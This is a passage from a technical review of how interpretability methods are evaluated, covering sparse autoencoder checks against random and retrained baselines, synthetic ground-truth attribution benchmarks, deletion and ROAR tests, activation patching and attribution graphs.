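Another check trains the SAE as usual but randomises the network under study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 labels per SAE by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, while the trained network had more of an advantage in smaller models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

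These labels may be correct, because without the control's noise a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying the activations by any matrix W turns Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ into Σⱼ aⱼ(Wfⱼ), which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse strengths. Random layers can therefore preserve structure that was already in the text, just as saliency maps of handwritten digits may remain partly correct after randomisation.

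The label scores don't measure how abstract the features are. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread grew with depth in the trained network, while most features in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. They conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

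### Texts that should activate a feature

Label scores also start from texts that activate the feature, so they can miss similar texts that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature, without a label, and asked it for 10 new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

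They applied this to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The generated texts were mostly fair tests. People judged 62 that had failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

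These insensitive features, which Tian and colleagues call "many", make up about 6% of the well-labelled ones. The true share could be higher, because they first excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled. Some features activated too rarely to provide 15 examples, and others did not activate even on shortened versions of their own examples.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use fewer active features by activating only the algebra feature on algebra texts. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on those texts, even though its label covers them. Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, so adding features to find finer concepts can make the average feature less dependable.

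In TopK SAEs, the limit on active features, k, is another cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in GPT-2. For rare features, the average share fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved.

When an SAE keeps more features (a larger k), the cutoff falls among weak features with nearly equal scores. If the scores are 5, 3, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, the gap at the cutoff is 1.98 for k = 2 but 0.01 for k = 4, so a slight change of wording can replace the fourth feature. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to keep weak features that made the cutoff ranked above their closest competitors after a paraphrase, which raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points.

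### Other seeds and other data

If an SAE finds the features a network really has, retraining it from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They suggest regarding an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends that researchers report stability across random starts alongside reconstruction error.

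Some features are far more reproducible than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures don't conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the model, the number of features and the matching rule all differ.

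Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for their lower frequency. Word fragments also appeared far more often in the labels of unstable features. But the unstable features from one SAE covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they weren't pure noise. Two SAEs can divide the same region along different axes, in which case the region may be real even though no single feature in it is.

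More training data helps to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched closely:

| Activations used for training | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
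| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Over the same range, reconstruction and sparse probing scores stayed close to the full SAE's. Two SAEs can therefore score nearly the same on these measures with mostly different features, which is much the same problem seen with the frozen baselines. Some features remain unstable even with far more data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

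### Evidence for trained features

Reproducibility also provides some of the best evidence for SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features nearly disappeared, though many labels still scored highly. The stable features of the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned in training. This doesn't prove that the model uses each of them, since principal components, the directions of greatest variance, are also reproducible and need not correspond to any concept.

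Trained SAEs also reconstruct activations better than random ones in other fields. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to numerical summaries of satellite data. With 16 active features, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for a frozen decoder. On a second dataset, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on vision models reconstructed each layer better than ones with random decoders while using fewer features. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) found that an SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained for a transformer trained on medical histories, compared with 78.6% for a sparse code built from principal components.

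These results agree with those of Korznikov and colleagues, whose trained SAEs also beat the baselines in every comparison of reconstruction. Both sets of results show that training finds directions suited to the data, but the experiment with 3,200 known features showed that such directions can still be wrong.

Some proponents reply that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong task. *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) states this position in its title. Probing and steering both start with a known concept, so simpler methods can use labelled examples and do well, as they did in AxBench. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs testing, because a feature with a convincing label may come from a random direction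 or disappear when the SAE is retrained.

SAE features carry information about other parts of a network. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) matched single neurons in Gemma and Llama models with the SAE features closest to their weights. They then generated texts from each feature's description and checked whether these activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. The SAE descriptions passed in 33% to 49% of cases, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Their own method passed in 46% to 71% of cases. It splits a neuron's weights, without activation data, into parts that each promote a small set of words.

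## Tests on data with a known answer

Ordinary photographs aren't labeled to show which pixels are informative, but an experimenter who builds the images can choose those pixels and then measure how much importance an attribution gives them. The tests of concepts with planted timestamps and of sparse autoencoders with 3,200 known features took a similar approach. But the informative inputs aren't always the ones a network uses, so researchers disagree about what the known answer should be.

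### A linear benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, began with a rule: an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They then generated images of 8 by 8 pixels as

x = λ₁ · a · y + λ₂ · d · ρ + λ₃ · η

where y is the class (1 or −1), a is the signal pattern, d is the distractor pattern, ρ is the distractor's random strength in that image, and η is noise that is correlated between pixels. The layout matches that of the earlier simulation by Haufe and colleagues, so the upper right corner contains only the distractor. Any importance there is a false positive under the rule, even though a good classifier uses those pixels to cancel the distractor where it overlaps the signal, in the upper left.

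The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with λ₁ between 0 and 0.08. The linear classifiers they trained on these datasets were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They scored each map in two ways. The first, AUROC, measures how well the map separates informative pixels from uninformative ones, and guessing would score 0.5. The second is the share of informative pixels among those scoring above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it. This measure mostly ignores informative pixels with low scores, because a classifier may not need every informative pixel.

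At the highest signal strength, the linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly. SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP did moderately well. LIME levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one pixel's values across images and measure the loss of accuracy. In one dataset, LRP and the shuffling methods gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contains only distractor.

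The pattern methods' success on this benchmark mainly confirms that their formula works on data that meet its assumptions. The answer key marks the pixels that vary with the class. A pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the classifier's output, which closely follows the class when the classifier is accurate.

The informative pixels were also the same in every image. For a single image, PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced maps that closely matched their average maps over all images and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same place, but it could when an object can appear anywhere.

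### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmark to nonlinear tasks. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. Each of the four tasks has two classes:

| Task | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it |
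| Moving | A T or an L at any position, in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes, with either the same sign or opposite signs |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. If a pixel inside the shape has the value 1 + b, a neighbour just outside has a value close to b, and a network can subtract the neighbour's value to recover the shape. The neighbour has the same role as x₂ in the two-input example of a distractor.

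The researchers trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every task, and a linear classifier only on the tasks it can solve. They tested 16 attribution methods along with four controls that ignore the network: two edge detectors, a random map and the image itself. One of their measures is the share of total importance that falls on the shapes. Another takes the average distance the importance would have to move to match the answer, divides it by the longest distance in the image, and subtracts the result from 1. A map with a large error can still score near 0.9 on this second measure. If half of a map's importance is in the right place and the other half has to move 20 pixels, the average distance is 10 pixels and the longest is about 89, so the map scores 0.89 on the second measure but 0.5 on the first.

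Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as expected if the methods credit suppressors. No method was consistently best. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, an edge detector with no access to the network, beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and XOR tasks. However, the moving shapes had to stand out strongly for the networks to reach the required 80% accuracy. Clark and colleagues accept that this makes the moving task easier for edge detectors than most real tasks. Networks with similar accuracy could also yield very different maps.

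PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but worse on moving shapes than on fixed ones. They tend to reproduce both shapes, which happens to be correct for XOR because both are always present. When the shapes move, a fixed pattern for each unit averages over many positions.

The XOR task also exposes a problem with the rule that an input must be associated with the target. Half the images in each class have a positive T and half have a negative one, and the same is true of the L, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues state that their answer for this task agrees with the earlier rule, but applied to one pixel at a time, the rule would exclude every pixel in both shapes. Their answer depends on a second condition, which also allows inputs that determine the class by construction.

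### Synthetic lesions in brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added artificial lesions to slices from brain scans. One class contained slices without lesions, and the other contained slices with two lesions, each 10 pixels across, in the upper half of the image. A second dataset had the same lesions on a background of artificial noise. The networks classified 94% of the brain slices and 98% of the noise images correctly.

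The researchers compared the maps of 200 images with the lesions' true positions. Almost every method had a high AUROC, which was misleading because the lesions were small. The lesions in an image cover about 157 of its 26,880 pixels. If a map ranked 5% of the other pixels above every lesion pixel, its AUROC would still be 0.95, but more than 1,300 wrong pixels would come before the first lesion pixel. Budding and colleagues therefore preferred measures based on the highest-ranked pixels.

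On those measures, the plain gradient did relatively well with both backgrounds. Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and PatternNet mostly redrew the background, which is what one would expect for Guided Backpropagation from the proofs about image recovery. The gradient, LRP's z rule and PatternAttribution sometimes marked lesions in images that had none, mostly in the brain scans, and a clinician could easily mistake these marks for real lesions.

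PatternNet did poorly on this test despite its near-perfect score on the linear benchmark. The tests differ in many ways, but the lesions' changing positions are a likely cause, since PatternNet also did worse on moving shapes in *XAI-TRIS*.

### Patterns fitted near one input

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal, which turns a local linear approximation into a pattern, in response to this weakness. It beat other attribution methods on planted shapes from *XAI-TRIS*. Edge detectors matched or beat it on only one task, moving shapes on a smoothed background, where the sharp outlines are easy to detect.

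The researchers also used 7,500 brain slices of 128 by 128 pixels, each with three to five artificial lesions. The task was to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. Compactness was 4π times a lesion's area divided by the square of its perimeter, which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Compact lesions scored at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4. In the examples they show, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did, and the edge detectors failed because the lesions had no clear edges.

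For each dataset and network, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the settings that brought a method's maps closest to the correct answer on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings, LIME had one, and the gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation had none. Some of PatternLocal's lead may come from this tuning, which nobody can do on real data because the correct answer is unknown. LIME is the most informative comparison because PatternLocal can start from the same linear approximation.

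*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended patterns to models that add up a separate function of each input. These models can also give importance to suppressors, although people often regard them as interpretable without any further method.

### Controlling what the network can see

Planting a signal in the data shows which inputs are informative, but not which ones the network uses. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) instead controlled the network's connections in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. An earlier test put four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own photograph. But if two photographs show dogs of different breeds, the network may use features of both dogs as evidence for one breed, so attribution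 to the second dog could be correct.

Their own test, DiFull, removes this uncertainty. The network processes each of the four photographs in a grid separately, and the score for a class comes from only one of them. The other three cannot affect that score, so any attribution to them is wrong. The top left and bottom right photographs belong to the same class, so the test also shows whether a method highlights everything that looks like that class. The researchers made 2,000 attributions per method, using grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

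Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM gave credit to both photographs of the repeated class, because it weights each channel by its average slope. If a channel has an activation of 6 in both photographs, with a slope of 1 in the connected one and 0 in the other, the average slope is 0.5. The map then shows 3 in both places, although the true contributions are 6 and 0. A method that covers the image with random masks also did poorly, because irrelevant pixels get credit whenever they share a mask with relevant ones.

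Failing this test proves that a method can be wrong about what the network uses, but passing it proves much less. Guided Backpropagation passed, although a method that returned a copy of the connected photograph would also pass. The test also doesn't measure whether a method picks out the right pixels within that photograph.

Rao and colleagues also found that comparisons between methods are often unfair. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer but carry gradient methods back to the pixels, through many more layers. When Rao and colleagues stopped Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, both located the right photograph in the original grid test about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the maps also helped. On the VGG19 network, blurred Integrated Gradients at the pixel level did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

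### Watermarks with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested a common use of attribution, which is to find out whether a network relies on a shortcut. They started with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third, on none.

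Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped predict the class. A useful attribution method should therefore give the watermark more importance in these networks than in those trained on the second version.

The five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, barely distinguished networks trained with the watermark as a clue from those trained with it evenly distributed. They gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. A highlighted watermark therefore gave almost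 no information about whether the network used it as a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance depends mainly on salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the image. As evidence, they reversed the encoding of brightness so that dark pixels had high values, without changing how the pictures looked. Two methods, Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε rule, then gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This change probably occurred because the methods multiply by the input, and a bright watermark now has values near zero.

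The study used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". The sign might have distinguished the networks better. Some of the importance assigned to watermarks may also have been correct. It was highest in the networks trained without watermarks, and adding watermarks to half the test images lowered those networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. Even so, the methods remain unreliable for detecting shortcuts.

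### True to the data or true to the model

Most of these benchmarks count any importance given to a suppressor as an error. Whether that is right depends on what an attribution should describe. One standard, often called "true to the data", requires an important input to tell us something about the target. The other, "true to the model", requires the model's output to depend on it. They disagree in two cases:

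| Input | True to the data | True to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, and the model uses it | May get credit | Gets credit |
| Suppressor: uninformative alone, but the model uses it | Gets none | Gets credit |
| Informative, but the model ignores it | May get credit | Gets none |

The best argument for the first standard is that a correct description of a model's arithmetic can mislead people. Wilming and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex is a suppressor. A clinician who sees that sex was important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, if they know it doesn't, that the model is unreliable.

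*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects this to collider bias, a misleading association that appears when we hold fixed a variable that two unrelated causes both affect. In the two-input example, x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε. Among cases where x₁ is 2, y is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 2. A higher x₂ therefore seems to go with a lower y, although the two are unrelated in the data as a whole.

Wilming and colleagues add that correlated inputs can't vary independently. A method that changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed may run the model on combinations that never occur, and the model's behaviour on those combinations may not matter in practice.

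The best argument for the second standard is that the model needs the suppressor. With the variances used earlier, 1 for y and 4 for ε, x₁ alone explains 20% of the variance of y and x₂ alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added, as SHAP does, gives x₁ 60% of the credit and x₂ 40%. An engineer who saw a zero for x₂ might remove its sensor, which would make the predictions much worse.

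The same argument applies to the medical example. Two patients with the same marker level can get different diagnoses because one is a man and the other a woman. This may be medically sound, but an auditor checking whether a model uses sex needs to know about it, and an attribution of zero to sex would hide it. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing how a model depends on its inputs can help with debugging, but they consider this insufficient without the distribution of the training data.

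The first standard can also be hard to apply to real data. *XAI-TRIS* counts the XOR shapes as important, even though their pixels, like suppressors, are useless alone and useful in combination. The shapes differ from suppressors because they determine the class when the data is generated, whereas the distractor doesn't. Someone working with real data may not know this, as an experimenter who built the data would. *cc-Shapley*, which argues that measures of importance need causal knowledge, also notes that inputs can carry information together that none of them carries alone.

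Both standards are valid because they answer different questions. A scientist looking for brain regions linked to a disease needs an answer that is true to the data, and may not need the model, because the association between each region and the disease can often be tested directly. Someone debugging a model, deciding whether an input is safe to remove, or checking whether the model uses a protected characteristic needs an answer that is true to the model. That answer has to include suppressors, preferably with a note that they correct other inputs.

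A shortcut is an input that is associated with the target in the training data and that the model uses, so finding one requires both standards. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that pass both tests. For a single linear unit, PatternAttribution does this automatically, because it multiplies each input's weight, which is zero if the unit ignores the input, by its pattern, which is zero if the input is a suppressor. This advantage doesn't reliably carry over to deep networks, since PatternAttribution marked false lesions in healthy brain scans.

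## Deleting inputs and changing activations

Planting a signal requires specially built data. On ordinary data, researchers can instead remove the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. They can also change activations inside the network, which tests claims about hidden units and features more directly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes inputs in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each removal. An insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order. With a good ranking, the score falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion, so a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve count as good results. The heat-map test that favoured PatternAttribution was a deletion test.

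Suppose a classifier starts the score for "cat" at 0.1, adds 0.5 if at least one ear is visible, and adds 0.3 if the tail is visible. A photograph has four patches: left ear, right ear, tail and grass. Two attributions both rank the left ear first and the grass last, but disagree about which patch comes second:

| Second in the ranking | Test | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
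| Right ear | Deletion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Tail | Deletion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Right ear | Insertion | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Tail | Insertion | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.725 |

The deletion test favours ranking the two ears together, because the score for ears disappears only when both are removed. The insertion test favours ranking the tail ahead of the second ear, because the second ear adds nothing to the score once the first is present. If each patch added a fixed amount to the score, the two curves would mirror each other and the tests would always agree.

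Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare single points on these curves with the full score. For the top two patches, comprehensiveness is 0.5 for the two ears and 0.3 for an ear and the tail. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.3 for the two ears and 0 for an ear and the tail. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as the most common measures of token importance.

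### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike any the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from missing information.

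A steep deletion curve can have the same cause. Comparing it with the curve for a random ranking only partly solves the problem, because a ranking that removes one solid area creates a different kind of strange image from one that removes scattered pixels.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
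2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy in the new network means a better attribution. The researchers tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each setting.

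The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, at every level and on every dataset. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

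The three basic methods did poorly partly because their scores are signed, so strongly negative pixels rank at the bottom. Squaring the scores moves these pixels near the top, and this alone raised the methods' results to slightly above random.

### The wrong model, and a bias towards blur

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs. Only four contained the signal, but all 16 contained a distractor about ten times as strong. They removed inputs according to what they called the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began to remove the informative inputs.

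They present this as an argument for retraining, but the 12 inputs are suppressors, which the original linear model used to cancel the distractor. Its accuracy therefore depended on them, while the retrained models could cancel the distractor with the remaining inputs. The ranking is the worst possible only if an attribution should be true to the data. If it should be true to the model, the test without retraining gave the more relevant result.

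Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020) also distinguishes deletion, which measures one particular model, from ROAR, which reveals more about which features matter in the dataset. Redundancy is another limitation, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more damaging objection. Blurring an attribution map without using the network or the image can't add any information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix other problems with ROAR.

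The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total size. Neither choice depends on the network:

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A retrained network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered gaps, but not for the loss of a bird's whole head. This may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

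Blurring a map by averaging neighbouring scores can remove noise, and Rao and colleagues found that it also helped methods locate the right photograph in tests where the answer was known. But a better ROAR score alone doesn't show that a map contains more information about the network. The test would be fairer if it compared maps at the same level of blur and included random rectangles as a control.

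Another solution is to train the original model to handle missing inputs. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in hidden tokens. During training, the share of hidden tokens ranges from none to all, so prompts with deletions resemble its training data and the test applies to the model itself. This can't help with models that others have already trained in the usual way.

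In a different use of retraining, Nourbakhsh and colleagues insert attribution maps from a translation model into the attention layers of a smaller student model and measure how much the student's translations improve. Maps based on attention helped most, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave smaller and less consistent gains. However, they computed the maps using the target translation, so a map can reveal part of the answer. The gains also correlated closely with how easily a transformer could learn to reproduce the maps. The test is therefore better evidence that a map is useful to another network than that it is faithful to the translation model.

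### Equal scores for different explanations

Recent studies still rely on deletion without retraining. Afifi applied it to six networks that plan delivery routes. Deleting the location that the gradient ranked highest changed the network's choice of next stop in about half of the steps. The average rates of such changes across the six networks were within 0.02 of each other for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

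But the three methods gave different inputs the most weight. In the attention-only networks, the gradient assigned about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, more than 40%, to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT put most weight on a group of inputs that includes the current state of the route.

The test can't support Afifi's conclusion that the methods are equally faithful. It deletes whole locations, each with its demand, time window and position, so it can't show which of these properties mattered. Two methods that pick the same location for different reasons will get the same score.

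For models that reason about images and text, Yuan and colleagues compared eight methods on six benchmarks. They kept each model's written response fixed, removed or restored tokens from the image and the prompt, and measured the average likelihood of the response. Here are some of the results for the Qwen3-VL-8B model on the MMStar benchmark, where each method ranks image and text tokens together:

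| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces tokens | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace, which follows a few steps of reasoning | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE, which adds up all indirect routes | 0.581 | 0.180 |

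VTRACE, their own method, also came first on the other five benchmarks. Earlier methods tended to rank relevant parts of the image below option letters and punctuation. VTRACE corrects for this by measuring how much the response's likelihood falls when the image, the text or both are removed, then rescaling the image scores to match. This correction contributed little to its lead. Removing it lowered the average insertion area from 0.610 to 0.602, whereas removing the indirect routes lowered it to 0.470.

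The correction also measures nearly the same thing as the test, which gives VTRACE a small advantage. Another weakness is that the test keeps the earlier words of the response in place when it scores the later ones. If the response has already mentioned a badge, deleting the officer's cap from the image may hardly affect the words that follow, even if the cap led the model to mention the badge.

### Activation patching

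The same approach works inside a network. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures the change in the output. The copied activation is at least a value that the network produces, unlike a grey square placed over part of an image.

In the toy network, the input (4, 2) gives h₁ = 8, h₂ = 1 and a cat score of 7. The input (0, 0) gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and a score of −1. Copying h₁ from the first run into the second raises the score from −1 to 7, while copying h₂ changes nothing because it is 1 in both runs. Unit h₁ accounts for the whole difference between the two scores, even though h₂ affects both.

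Testing every activation this way takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two original runs and one backward pass:

change in output ≈ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · gᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation in the second run, a′ᵢ is its value in the first, and gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to that activation in the second run. The formula has the same form as gradient times input. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions it as a way to find which parts of a network form a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a task.

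For h₁, the estimate is exact because the score is a linear function of h₁. The estimate can be wrong when there is a ReLU between the activation and the score. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are activations in a larger network, and we copy them one at a time from a run where they are (4, 2) into a run where they are (0, 0). The estimated effects are 4 and −4, but the true effects are 3 and 0. The estimate for x₂ is wrong because h₁ is inactive at (0, 0), so the slope there leaves out the positive effect that x₂ has through h₁ when it rises to 2. Attribution patching is therefore better for choosing which activations to test than for replacing the test.

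### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that an activation matters, but not what it stands for or how it arose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed both questions with graphs of a language model's features. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs, the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with attention. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

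Replacing the MLPs with these predictions produces a substitute model. For an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, they make the substitute match the original exactly. They add the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs as a fixed error term, and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. The input sum of any feature t is then a plain sum over the earlier features, tokens and error terms:

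hₜ = Σₛ aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of source s, and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature. Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph. A backward pass from feature t computes all its incoming edges, and repeating this for the sources traces the activation back to the tokens. Each edge is gradient times input, which is exact here because everything between two features is linear.

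In one example, the model completed an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The graph linked each of the last three words to features that promote its first letter, and those features to others that promote "DAG". The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

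A graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by suppressing a group of features in the original and checking whether the later features and the output change as predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is about the same size and ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The separate paths seem real, but the graph doesn't predict the model's exact answer.

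Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions got much worse over longer distances, because errors build up from layer to layer. The checks on individual examples were also lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

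The graphs leave much of the behaviour unexplained. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the tokens through the graph, and 39% came from error terms. By a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each step, the graph accounted for 80%. In another example, Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were errors.

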